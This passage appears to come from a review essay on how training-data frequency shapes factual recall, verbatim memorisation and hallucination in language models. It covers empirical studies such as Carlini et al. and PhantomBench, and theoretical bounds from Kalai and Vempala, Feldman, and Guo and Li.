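In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models on a copy of Wikipedia in which they had labelled mentions of each person or thing, including nicknames and pronouns. The number of passages mentioning both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy better than page views did. But frequency did not fully determine which facts a model knew. During training, their largest model forgot 5.2% of the facts in the most frequent group (over 1,000 passages) and learned 8% of those in the rarest (1 to 10).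 Among the most frequent facts, the ones it got right had more often appeared with both names spelled out, rather than as "he" or "the team", which suggests that models learn more from some mentions than from others.

### Passages copied word for word

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, provided the matching evidence on verbatim memorisation. They took passages from the Pile, a public training corpus, and measured how often the GPT-Neo models trained on it reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. The share rose roughly with the logarithm of three things: the number of copies in the corpus, the size of the model and the length of the prompt. A tenfold increase in size added 19 percentage points. For the 6-billion-parameter model, lengthening the prompt from 50 to 450 tokens raised the share from 33% to 65%. (These shares come from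 a sample deliberately rich in repeated text. For the whole corpus, the estimate was at least 1%.)

GPT-Neo may have completed some passages from its training text through good prediction rather than memory, so Carlini and colleagues gave the same passages to GPT-2 models, which had trained on different text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Most of GPT-Neo's completions must therefore have come from its training on those passages.

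A later paper, *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), also found that longer prompts made models recite more training text, especially larger models. The effect of duplicates in the training data varies a good deal between corpora. Carlini and colleagues also tested OPT, a family of models trained on a partly overlapping corpus from which the developers had removed duplicates. The OPT model with 66 billion parameters recited less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model, which has 125 million.

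Memorisation also depends on the size of the corpus. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, added the same texts to corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. Memorisation increased more slowly with the number of copies in the larger corpus. A hundred copies of a text therefore have less effect in a larger corpus, which is another reason not to apply one model's threshold to another.

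### Comparing the two curves

Models answer questions about facts more accurately and recite passages more often as exposure increases, as the predictive version of the shared-cause claim requires, but the two increases occur at different numbers of exposures. The table also includes a result from *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) on how many exposures a small model needed before it recited text from books.

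| Study | Model | Task | Exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kandpal and colleagues | BLOOM, 176 billion | Answer a question | 10 relevant documents | 25% correct |
| Kandpal and colleagues | BLOOM, 176 billion | Answer a question | 10,000 relevant documents | Over 55% correct |
| Carlini and colleagues | GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | Recite a passage | 100 copies | 53.6% recited |
| *Positional Fragility in LLMs* | 1 billion | Recite a passage | About 64 copies | Substantial recital |
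| Wei and colleagues | 8 billion | Answer an inserted question | 1 copy | Accuracy begins to rise |
| Wei and colleagues | 8 billion | Recite a passage | 16 copies | Recital begins to show |

The first three rows suggest that models need far less exposure to recite a passage than to answer a factual question. GPT-Neo recited half the passages it had seen 100 times, while a model 65 times as large needed thousands of relevant documents to answer half the questions. This is surprising, because 50 correct tokens in a row should be harder to produce than one short answer. Wei and colleagues tested both tasks in the same model and found that reciting did take more exposure than answering.

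Differences between the tasks explain much of the difference in results. Wei and colleagues trained on PopQA questions together with their answers and then asked the same questions, so a correct answer required reciting only a few words. BLOOM had to learn the answer from documents that were mostly about something else. Carlini and colleagues gave GPT-Neo the easiest cue, 150 tokens of the original passage. In another of their measurements, only 15.8% of outputs matched the original when it appeared 100 times in the training data.

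So the two counts can differ widely, and which is higher depends on the prompt and on how the fact appears in the text. For example, a model may recite a notice that appears 100 times in its training text but fail to recall a fact that 100 documents mention. This is hard to reconcile with Niimi's picture of a single threshold at which a model switches from assembling to recalling.

### Many wordings and many copies

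Part of the gap arises because identical copies train a model to recite a text more than to use the facts in it. In a software licence copied 100 times, each token always follows the same tokens, so every copy raises the probability of the same continuation. If 100 documents state Dante's birthplace in different words, only the link between Dante and Florence stays the same, and a model that learns this link can answer a question phrased in a new way.

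Models combine what they learn about a fact from different wordings, but imperfectly. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for the same fact using different names for its subject, such as Pelé and Edson Arantes do Nascimento. In a preliminary test, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model gave inconsistent answers to 23.7% of such pairs.

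They also counted how often the training text mentioned each subject, both in total and under the name used in the question. When the question used the subject's standard name, the total still predicted Pythia's accuracy after they controlled for that name's frequency (partial correlation 0.148), but the name's frequency had almost no effect after they controlled for the total (−0.009). When the question used an alternative name, both counts predicted accuracy (0.146 and 0.064). Mentions of a subject under one name evidently help the model answer questions that use another, but all these correlations are weak.

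Wei and colleagues used synthetic biographies to compare training on paraphrases with training on identical copies. After many exposures, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases was better than the one trained on identical copies at questions that gave only a person's name. However, a model trained on reworded exam questions could not answer the originals.

### Concepts that do not exist

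Things that no training document mentions are at the bottom of the exposure scale. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) generated 62,411 names of things that do not exist by recombining parts of real names, such as a field called "entermolecule chemistry" and an event called "Methods in Intelligent Human". To screen out existing names, they discarded any that appeared in Dolma, a public corpus of over 2 trillion tokens. Because anything a model says about these things is invented, they counted every response that did not abstain as a hallucination.

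Hallucination rates on the full test of six widely used open models ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. The average was 16.2% on questions about whether a thing existed and 33.4% on questions about what a name meant. Larger models did not reliably hallucinate less. On a subset of invented terms, Llama 3 70B supplied a meaning 51% of the time, compared with 26% for the 8-billion-parameter version.

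All these names had an exposure count of zero, at least in Dolma, yet the rate varied tenfold between models, and changing the wording of the question doubled it. Uneven coverage alone cannot explain these differences. All the models had been through post-training, which affects how readily a model declines to answer.

Jung and Gonen then compared the invented concepts with real ones, both rare (at most 15 matches in Dolma) and common (at least 500). They measured abstention in 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of concept. Abstention rates for invented concepts correlated strongly with those for rare concepts (r = 0.755) and much less with those for common ones (r = 0.322). When the models abstained, they also tended to do so in similar ways for invented and rare concepts, for example by expressing uncertainty or asking for context.

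This fits an exposure account, under which a model should treat things it has rarely encountered much like things it has never encountered. But the comparison measures how often models answer, not how often they are right, and an answer about a rare concept may be correct. Some of the correlation probably also arises because some models are more cautious overall, since those that declined most often on invented concepts tended to decline more often on real ones.

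### Rare passages that models recite

If the number of times a model sees a text determines whether it recites it, models should seldom recite text that appears in very few documents. Carlini and colleagues found rare passages that GPT-Neo recited, but most were easy to complete. They also found passages that it failed to recite even though its training data contained thousands of copies. In many of these cases, its output differed from the original only in unimportant characters.

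Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, examined the rare cases one by one. In a sample from the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, 94% of the recited passages occurred at least once in every five million training examples. They sorted the other 6% by hand:

| Kind of passage | Share of the rare cases |
|---|---|
| Template whose changing details were usually in the prompt | 54% |
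| Variant of other text, differing in spacing, punctuation or wording | 21% |
| Continuation of a pattern, such as a number sequence | 17% |
| Combination of frequent patterns | 8% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that models probably don't memorise a passage word for word after seeing it only once. Some passages that seemed to be examples of this had near-copies in the training text, which an exact search missed. Others were predictable enough for the model to complete before it had trained on them.

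Prashanth and colleagues reached a compatible result with a different method. Among passages with few copies, the ones Pythia recited were much more predictable than the rest, but predictability made little difference among heavily copied passages. The change came at about six copies, so they used that number to separate the two groups.

Both results further weaken the recital of rare text as evidence against the shared-cause claim. But the same reasoning raises doubt about the recital of much-copied text, which may be predictable too. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) counts a passage as memorised only when the model predicts it better than it could have by learning from all the other text. The paper tests this measure on strings from artificial languages with known grammars. The model memorised the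 most frequent of three strings first by the usual measure but last by the stricter one, because that string's patterns also occurred in many other strings, where the model could learn them.

It is less clear how far this applies to ordinary text. The GPT-2 comparison above is a cruder check of the same kind, and by that measure predictability explains only a small part of GPT-Neo's recital. Still, not all of the increase in recital with frequency comes from memory of particular passages.

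### Errors that are common in the text

Repetition makes answers more accurate only if the repeated text is true, so for contested claims the share of the text that is right matters more than the amount. Take the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, and suppose, for illustration, that 700 training documents present it as true and 300 as false. A calibrated model would repeat the myth in about 70% of samples, and one that always gave its most probable answer would repeat it every time. Training on ten times as many documents in the same proportions would not help.

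Counts of relevant documents include only those that mention the correct answer, so they miss documents that assert the wrong one. A document that debunks a myth usually states it first, so a proper test would have to count assertions and corrections separately. None of the studies above did this.

A related error can occur without any false document in the training data. Mallen and colleagues found that when a type of question has few possible answers, models often give the most common one, such as red for a question about colour. Nishida and colleagues give an example that may be similar, in which Pythia correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but answered "actor" when asked about his pseudonym, Jack Back. Badhe and colleagues attribute such errors to the training objective, because a model can often lower its loss on a rare fact by predicting a generic answer. Their example is a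 model that predicts that someone born in eighteenth-century France was a peasant.

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) found that OLMo-2, early in training, judged which of two things was larger by how often their names appeared in its training text. A model that works this way will be wrong whenever the larger one is named less often.

### What correlation cannot show

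Facts that appear often differ from rare ones in other ways, any of which could make them easier to learn. Many are simpler. Some are older, so they have had longer to spread. Sources also tend to agree about them, whereas two obscure web pages may give different birth dates for the same person.

It is also hard to separate how often a fact appears in training text from how well known it is. Kandpal and colleagues counted relevant documents in five corpora and found that the counts had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between corpora. A fact that is common in one corpus tends to be common in the others, so almost any measure of popularity will predict accuracy to some extent. Models can also answer some questions without knowing the particular fact. In PopQA, they did well on questions with a country as the answer, even when the subject was obscure, probably because names give clues to nationality.

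Kandpal and colleagues checked whether questions about rare facts were simply harder. People answering Natural Questions were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. But they had the source text in front of them, so the result shows that the questions were easy to answer from a page, not that the facts were equally easy to learn.

Their retraining test is better evidence. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model, then trained it again without the documents relevant to selected questions, about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents and changed little on those with few, where it was already poor. The documents therefore contribute to the answers. Because the test removed all of a question's relevant documents at once, it doesn't show how much each additional document helps, which is what an exposure curve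 is supposed to describe.

How predictable a passage is can also affect whether a model recites it, which makes the effect of frequency harder to isolate. The passages that every GPT-Neo model recited were mostly code and widely copied text such as open-source licences, which may be easier to predict as well as more frequent. Carlini and colleagues found that T5, another family of models, reproduced passages with 138 to 158 copies more easily than those with 159 to 196, because the first group was mostly blank space.

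Wei and colleagues chose at random how often to insert each passage, so they could separate the effect of the number of copies from that of the book's popularity. Their 1-billion-parameter models recited passages from popular and unpopular books about equally well, and the 8-billion-parameter models did only slightly better on the popular ones. The number of copies of a passage therefore seems to affect recitation much more than how widely people discuss the book. If that holds generally, the knowledge density of a subject poorly predicts which texts about it a model can recite.

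## Proofs about facts seen only once

Counting studies show that models make more errors on rare facts, but not whether a better model could avoid those errors. Several theorems address this question by describing what any learning algorithm can achieve with a limited sample. These results depend on the facts or examples that appear exactly once in the sample.

### Estimating what a sample has missed

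Suppose a corpus contains ten statements of birthdays. Four give Albert Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and a nurse, a baker and a bus driver have one statement each. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next statement will be about someone new as the share of statements whose fact appears exactly once, here 3/10. I. J. Good published the method in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's.

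If one of the ten statements is left out at random, it will be new to someone who has read the other nine only if it is about the nurse, the baker or the bus driver. The chance of that is exactly 3/10. The estimate works by assuming that an eleventh statement is about as likely to be new as the one left out.

Ten statements are too few for a reliable estimate. With a million independent observations, the estimate has a 99% probability of being within about 0.6 percentage points of the true value, by a guarantee that Kalai and colleagues use in their proofs. When applied to facts, this estimate is called the monofact rate.

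### Kalai and Vempala's lower bound

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) used the monofact rate to prove a minimum rate of hallucination. Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. One of their examples is what a woman called Alexa Wilkins had for lunch last Tuesday, and where. The theorem does not cover systematic facts such as 572 < 120,523, which follow from a rule.

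With probability at least 1 − δ,

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 3*q*/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ) / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of training documents and *q* is an upper limit on the ratio of true statements to false ones. The hallucination rate is the probability that a statement the model generates is false. For example, a model might be trained on a million documents, with a monofact rate of 0.30, miscalibration of 0.02 and a million false statements for every true one. With δ = 0.01, the last two terms are about 0.0003 and 0.006, so at least 27% of the model's statements are false.

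The proof relies on these assumptions:

- Each document states at most one fact, and the documents are independent draws from a source that does not change.
- The training text contains no falsehoods.
- False statements greatly outnumber true ones.
- Given the training text, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency.
- The model generates text without a prompt.

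By the Good–Turing estimate, about 30% of future statements will contain facts that are missing from the training text. A calibrated model must therefore give about 30% of its probability to unseen statements, because otherwise it would give seen facts more than their real share. Nearly all unseen statements are false, and the model cannot distinguish the true ones, so nearly all of that 30% goes to false statements.

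Calibration only constrains averages over statements to which the model assigns the same probability, so some of the 30% could go to seen facts in the same group as unseen ones. Kalai and Vempala show that this amount is small when unseen statements vastly outnumber seen ones.

Kalai and Vempala also define calibration over whole facts, counting all wordings of a fact together. Calibration over single words would not be enough, because trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it, are calibrated word by word but mostly generate gibberish. They acknowledge that calibration over facts is often infeasible to measure in a real model. Most tests of the bound therefore use small models and invented facts.

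Assuming clean training text makes the result stronger, since errors in the text would normally add to hallucination. The assumption about unseen statements is more doubtful. Once a corpus gives the nurse's birthday, the other 364 dates must be false for her, but any date is still possible for someone the corpus never mentions. Kalai and Vempala give a looser version for such cases, with a larger error term.

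Birthdays also show a weakness in the original bound. With 364 false dates for each true one, the term 3*q*/δ is about 0.82 at δ = 0.01, so the bound is uninformative unless more than about 82% of the statements are monofacts. It is much more informative for facts such as what Alexa Wilkins ate for lunch, which have far more possible false versions.

A larger corpus does not necessarily reduce the fraction of facts seen only once. Many kinds of data roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the *i*-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. Kalai and Vempala note that in such data the fraction of items appearing exactly once often stays constant as the sample grows.

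### A model that recites and invents

Kalai and Vempala also construct a calibrated model that hallucinates at no more than the monofact rate, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum. The model memorises every fact in its training text. It gives the unseen statements a total probability equal to the monofact rate, spread evenly among them, and divides the rest evenly among the memorised facts.

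For the ten-statement corpus, this model outputs one of the five known birthdays 70% of the time (14% for each). The other 30% of the time, it outputs a random unseen statement, which is nearly always false. Its miscalibration is at most the difference between 30% and the true share of new facts in future text. This difference is small for a large corpus.

This is the closest the theory comes to Niimi's "two sides of the same probabilistic process". A single calibrated distribution produces both the recited facts and the invented ones, and one number determines how much of each it produces. However, the model recites the nurse's birthday as often as Einstein's, although Einstein's appeared four times as often. All its errors are about facts it has never seen. The monofact rate therefore predicts how often the model invents facts overall, but it doesn't imply that the model does badly on the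 monofacts themselves.

A later model constructed by Kalai and colleagues gives the memorised answer to any question that the training data answered at least once. For other questions, it declines to answer as often as the training text does, and otherwise guesses evenly among the possible answers. Its accuracy on a birthday would rise from 1 in 365 to perfect after a single exposure, so, like the toy formula for birthdays, it overstates how well real models learn rare facts.

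Under the bound, a model can still avoid hallucination altogether by only repeating statements from error-free training text. It must then be miscalibrated by roughly the monofact rate, because it gives 100% of its probability to facts that make up only about 70% of future statements. Kalai and colleagues point out that such a model fails at the basic task of pretraining. A model that always outputs "I don't know" also avoids errors and fails in the same way.

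Whether training leads towards recital should depend partly on how often the text is repeated. The reciting model, if it matches the frequencies in its training text, has the lowest possible loss on that text. Its loss on a new statement is infinite, because it gives the statement zero probability and −log *p* grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. A single pass through a huge corpus always trains the model on new text and so favours calibration, while many passes through the same text favour recital. The same training objective can therefore lead to either fault, but this link between them depends on repetition of the whole corpus, not on differences in exposure between facts.

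The bound also applies mainly to base models. Kalai and Vempala reproduce figures from OpenAI in which GPT-4 is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Developers can accept somewhat worse calibration to get fewer false statements, although common scoring rules discourage this.

### Telling valid statements from invalid ones

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues derived a bound of this kind from a more general result, which covers prompts and answers such as "I don't know". It compares generating text with an easier task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. Half of the test items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half are errors chosen at random. Any language model can do this task if one counts a statement as accepted when the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, where *E*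 is the number of possible errors. The result is

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − *V*/*E* − miscalibration

where *V* is the number of valid statements.

The factor of 2 arises because each false statement that the model accepts adds 1/(2*E*) to the misclassification rate but more than 1/*E* to the error rate, since the model must have given it a probability above 1/*E*. Valid statements that the model rejects have too little probability. Calibration requires all the rejected statements together to have as much probability as they have in real text, so the probability missing from the valid ones must go to false ones.

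Lecture notes by Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026), *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, consider the special case of a model that is equally likely to produce any valid statement. It makes no errors, has no miscalibration by this measure and classifies perfectly, so calibration alone does not force a model to hallucinate. But nobody could build this model from a limited sample, because they would have to know every valid statement, including those missing from the sample.

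A model can do no better than chance at classifying answers about an arbitrary fact missing from its training data. If it accepts 73 of the 365 possible birthdays for an unknown person, it rejects the true date 80% of the time and accepts a random wrong date 20% of the time, so on average it misclassifies half the items. Doubling this misclassification rate gives an error rate of nearly 100% on such questions. The Good–Turing method again estimates their share of all questions, this time from the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer.

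The resulting bound is useful for birthdays because its term for the number of wrong answers is only 2/364, or about 0.005, down from 0.82. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once among 100 million examples, the model gets at least 18% wrong, minus any miscalibration. The bound needs a lot of data, though, because with a million examples the allowance for sampling error alone is 0.12.

Kalai and colleagues show in the 2026 version that adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem. A calibrated model says "I don't know" about as often as the text does, whether or not it knows the answer itself.

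The general inequality also covers errors that have nothing to do with rarity, because a model can fail to recognise valid statements for many reasons:

- The model may be unsuited to the task. A trigram model predicts from "out of" alone, so it cannot choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "She lost it and was completely out of". It is wrong at least half the time over the "she" and "he" versions, however often it has seen both.
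- The problem may be too hard to compute, such as decrypting a message without the key.
- The question may differ from anything in training. An example is whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier.
- The training text may contain errors, which the model repeats.

The inequality applies to many kinds of hallucination, which counts against the claim that uneven coverage is the sole cause of hallucination and memorisation. These hallucinations all involve a failure to distinguish valid statements from invalid ones, and thin coverage is only one source of that failure.

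Invented academic references, Niimi's main example, may have a cause other than facts being seen only once. Except for very recent papers, Kalai and Vempala expect few references to be monofacts, because papers also appear on authors' web pages, in CVs and in several indexes. Their theorem therefore gives no statistical reason for a model to invent titles, and they suggest limited capacity as an alternative explanation. Kalai and colleagues similarly attribute invented titles to how neural networks represent them, which is less reliable than a database. Their argument is weaker for rarer details such as volume and page numbers.

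### Why accurate learning can require memorisation

A separate theorem covers the memorisation of examples seen once. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, studied algorithms that learn to label examples, such as photographs of birds. In Feldman's sense, an algorithm has memorised an example's label if it gives that label after training on the example but would be unlikely to give it otherwise. The degree of memorisation is the difference between the two probabilities. A model that always gives the nurse's birthday after seeing it once in training, but could only guess it otherwise, scores 1 − 1/365. By this definition, a model has memorised any arbitrary fact that it knows only because of one training example, even if it cannot recite any sentence stating the fact.

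Feldman models the data as a mixture of many subgroups, such as species of bird seen from particular angles. Suppose that one of *n* training examples is the only member of its subgroup. Remembering its label is useful if the subgroup's true frequency is around 1/*n*, because more members will probably appear, but useless if the frequency is far lower. One example is not enough to tell which is the case, so the best algorithm memorises all such labels, including those of outliers and even some that are wrong.

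Each example seen once that the algorithm fails to fit adds τ₁ to the algorithm's expected error, where τ₁ is the average true frequency of items seen exactly once. For 50,000 samples from 50,000 items that follow Zipf's law, τ₁ is about 0.47/*n*, and about 17% of the samples appear once. With ten equally common labels, an algorithm that fits none of the examples seen once has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the minimum of 15%.

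The minimum error rate also follows from the same 17%. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 17% of future examples will be of items that the algorithm has never seen. It can only guess their labels, and with ten labels it is wrong nine times in ten, which gives an overall error rate of about 15%. The best algorithm in this example memorises every item it has seen once and still errs on the unseen ones. Extensive memorisation and frequent errors therefore occur together for rare items, whereas Niimi associates memorisation with common ones.

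Limiting memorisation should then make errors more common, and some evidence suggests that it does. Differentially private training limits how much any single example can affect a model. Feldman cites a result in which it reduced accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 92.8% to 82.7%, and argues that such losses fall mainly on unusual examples. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang also found that image classifiers were significantly less accurate when trained without the examples whose labels they had memorised. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) adds that memorised rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of them.

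Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, proved that for some tasks an accurate model must encode nearly everything about many of its training examples, even details irrelevant to the task, rather than just their labels. One of these tasks is a simplified form of predicting the next symbol in a text.

Their other task, labelling clusters, shows the reason more clearly. Each cluster consists of long strings of zeros and ones that agree at certain positions and are random elsewhere. An algorithm can't tell from a single string which positions matter, so it has to store nearly the whole string to recognise later members of the cluster. A second string would differ from the first at about half of the random positions, and the algorithm could then discard those.

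In this setting, the need to store irrelevant detail is greatest for examples seen once and falls as similar examples accumulate. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) likewise finds memorisation necessary in some settings with only one relevant sample. Carlini and colleagues found the opposite trend in language models, which reproduced passages more often the more copies the training data contained. The results are compatible because Carlini's copies were identical, so extra copies did not show which details were irrelevant. New members of a cluster are more like paraphrases of a fact.

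Brown and colleagues prove that the model contains the information, but not that anyone could extract it. In experiments with small classifiers trained on artificial data, they did recover examples that appeared only once. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that it is uncertain how far such results apply to ordinary data. According to *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022), Raunak and colleagues used Feldman's theory to explain hallucinations in machine translation, but assumed without testing that the theory held there.

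### One cause or one statistic

The theorems share the premise that a model cannot infer some facts or labels from the rest of its data, so it has to store them or guess. This gives hallucination and memorisation a common origin in the data, and it is the best theoretical argument for the claim that they share a cause.

But examples seen once have different roles in the proofs. The model memorises them in the proofs by Feldman and by Brown and colleagues, whereas in Kalai and Vempala's they indicate how many facts the model has never seen. Duplicating every document in the ten-statement corpus would lower the monofact rate from 30% to zero but add no new birthdays, so there would be just as many that a model cannot know. Kalai and Vempala's theorem would no longer apply, because the copies are not independent. The monofact rate is therefore a sign of missing knowledge and not its cause, although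 duplication may still make a model more likely to recite the documents.

The theorems also hold for any learning algorithm, so they can't identify the mechanism inside a neural network. They support a corpus-wide form of the predictive version, in which models invent more when more facts appear only once, but they leave the single-mechanism version open. None of them implies that word-for-word recital increases with exposure, which is the other half of Niimi's claim.

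### Monofacts in scientific data

A model makes a discovery when it generates a true statement that no training document contains. Kalai and Vempala's assumptions make this almost impossible, because they treat every unseen statement as equally likely to be true. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) replaces that assumption with a "frontier" of plausible unseen statements, each with a moderate chance of being true. On this frontier, a model would average one hallucination per discovery if that chance is one half, and nine if it is one in ten.

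They then varied the monofact rate in training sets built from real scientific data. For materials, they drew the training sets from a November 2024 database snapshot and tested the models on formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 snapshot. A monofact was a chemical system (a set of elements, such as iron and oxygen) with only one example in the training set. For DNA, the models had to propose a single edit to a 200-base sequence that would produce a given pattern of activity in three cell types. A sequence was a monofact if it shared no stretch of more than 150 bases with any other.

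Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, on sets of 4,000 to 20,000 examples with monofact rates from 0 to 100%. These rates describe the fine-tuning sets, not the far larger pretraining text. In both fields and both models, a higher monofact rate led to more discoveries, defined as exact matches with the recorded material or edit. More reasoning increased the number of discoveries but did not remove the trend.

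On unseen materials from the same snapshot as the training data, gpt-oss-20b produced more discoveries and more hallucinations as the monofact rate rose. This is good evidence that both come from what the model generates beyond its training data. The trend disappeared when the researchers trained the model for three or five passes instead of one. Calibration error then rose with the monofact rate, while discoveries stayed roughly flat. This fits the theory, in which the monofact rate predicts how much a model invents only if the model is calibrated.

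The researchers also checked whether variety, rather than monofacts, explained the discoveries. They built sets of 10,000 examples that all covered the same 5,000 chemical systems, and discoveries still increased with the monofact rate. But coverage also becomes more uneven as the rate rises. At a rate of zero, every system has two examples, while at 40%, 4,000 systems have one example each and the other 1,000 have six each. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the monofacts or the uneven coverage produced the extra discoveries.

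## Proofs about limited storage

The theorems about facts seen only once concern facts missing from the training text. But a model might not have room to store every fact even if the text covered them all. Guo and Li study this case in an idealised setting where the training data contain every true claim and every other plausible claim is false. The model only has to recognise the true claims.

Computer scientists call this task membership testing. A membership tester stores information about a set and uses it to judge whether a given item belongs to the set. Here the set contains the known facts, and the items are plausible claims such as "the nurse was born on 3 May". The tester's memory is what the model's parameters store about those facts.

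### The Bloom filter

The Bloom filter, which Burton Howard Bloom devised in 1970, is a well-known membership tester. Google's Chrome browser once used one to check web addresses against a list of malicious sites. The filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. To add an address, a program uses several hash functions to convert it into effectively random positions in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check an address, the program computes its positions in the same way and reads the bits there. If any bit is 0, the address can't be on the list. If all are 1, the filter accepts it.

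A Bloom filter never misses an address on the list, but it wrongly reports some harmless addresses as listed because the listed addresses have by chance set all the bits it checks for them. With 10 bits of memory per listed address, it wrongly reports about 1 harmless address in 120. The best possible design wrongly reports 1 in 1,024 with the same memory.

A thought experiment shows where 1,024 comes from. Imagine a long numbered list of random rules, each of which accepts 1 claim in 1,024. A given rule accepts all *n* facts with probability (1/1,024)^*n*, so the first rule that does so will be around number 1,024^*n* on the list. Since 1,024 is 2^10, writing down that number takes about 10*n* bits, or 10 bits per fact. This rule still accepts 1 falsehood in 1,024, because it was chosen only for accepting the facts.

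### Storage per fact

Guo and Li prove a general version of this result, in which the tester gives each claim a score between 0 and 1. Let *P* be the distribution of scores on facts and *Q* the distribution on falsehoods. The minimum memory is

bits per fact = Σ *P*(*x*) log₂(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*))

where the sum runs over the possible scores *x*. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how different *P* is from *Q*. If several pairs of distributions meet the required error limits, the pair with the smallest divergence sets the minimum. The theorem describes the limit in which there are many facts but vastly more plausible falsehoods.

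A tester that accepts every fact and 1 falsehood in 1,024 needs log₂(1,024) = 10 bits per fact, as in the thought experiment. If there are a million plausible falsehoods for each fact, the tester still accepts about 977 falsehoods per fact.

With the same 10 bits, a tester that rejects 10% of the facts can reduce accepted falsehoods to about 315 per fact. If it rejects half the facts, it can accept fewer than one falsehood for every four facts. When the only answers are yes and no, a tester with limited memory must therefore choose between forgetting and hallucinating.

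Guo and Li also prove that a tester with finite memory cannot eliminate false acceptances unless it rejects everything. This applies only when the supply of plausible falsehoods is unlimited. With a million plausible falsehoods per fact, an exact record of which claims are true would take about 21 bits per fact.

### Why some falsehoods get the same score as facts

A model short of memory could make several kinds of error, such as forgetting some facts or giving everything a middling score. Guo and Li show which kind gives the lowest loss under the logarithmic loss used to train language models. A fact with score *x* incurs a loss of −ln *x*, and a falsehood with score *x* incurs −ln(1 − *x*).

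They prove that only one pattern of scores achieves the lowest loss for a given amount of memory. In that pattern, every fact gets the same score, a fraction of the falsehoods also gets that score, and all other falsehoods get 0. The fraction is 2^−*b*, where *b* is the number of bits of memory per fact.

The reason is that a claim must be false if it has a score that no fact ever receives, so the model might as well give it 0. The model can't distinguish the remaining falsehoods from facts, so it has to give them the same score. Completely forgetting a fact would mean giving it a score of 0, which incurs an infinite loss. No cut-off can therefore separate these falsehoods from facts, because a cut-off low enough to accept any fact also accepts all the falsehoods that share its score.

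The model's confidence in these falsehoods depends on how the loss weights facts and falsehoods. With 10 bits per fact, the facts and these falsehoods share a score of 0.999 if the average loss on facts counts as much as the average loss on falsehoods. But if every claim counts equally and there are a million falsehoods per fact, only 1 in 978 of the claims with the shared score is true, so the best shared score is about 0.001 and the model has almost no confidence in any claim, including the facts. The theorem therefore shows that some falsehoods must get the same score as facts, but the model is highly confident in them only if training gives facts far more weight than their share of plausible claims. Pretraining never labels claims as true or false, so it is unclear which weighting describes it better.

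### Hallucination without uneven coverage

In this setting, the training data cover every fact equally, yet the model still hallucinates. Hallucination therefore does not require uneven coverage. It does not require rarity either, since the proof holds however often the model encounters each fact. This contradicts the sole-cause version of the shared-cause claim. It does not test the predictive version, because exposure does not vary here and so can't predict anything.

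The theorem gives more support to the single-mechanism version. The same stored bits make the model accept both the facts and the falsehoods, so recognition and hallucination come from one memory. A claim about how much a model stores per fact, with exposure as one influence on that amount, would fit the theorem better than Niimi's claim about exposure alone.

However, recognising a fact takes much less storage than reciting it. Ten bits are enough to recognise a random 13-digit number with an error rate of 1 in 1,024, but producing the number from its owner's name takes 43 bits. A model with 20 bits per number would rarely accept a wrong number, but it could almost never recite the right one. The theorem therefore doesn't show when word-for-word recital begins.

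### Tests on strings, identifiers and ISBNs

Guo and Li tested the prediction on 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. They trained very small transformers (the kind of network used in language models) to give these strings high scores and all other strings low ones. The transformers had 8,767 to 33,085 parameters. Each training step included every true string and an equal number of new false ones, so after 30,000 steps each true string had appeared 30,000 times. With that many exposures, the toy formula for birthdays would give a probability above 0.999.

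In the network with one parameter per string, most false strings scored close to 0, but a visible minority scored as high as the true ones. The network used about 12% more information than the theorem's minimum for its error rates. In one run that minimum was 1.61 bits per string, and with that much information about a third of the false strings should score the same as the true ones. Giving true strings more weight in training improved recall but made the network accept far more false strings. The pattern held when true strings made up as much as 30% of all possible strings, although the networks were then further from the minimum.

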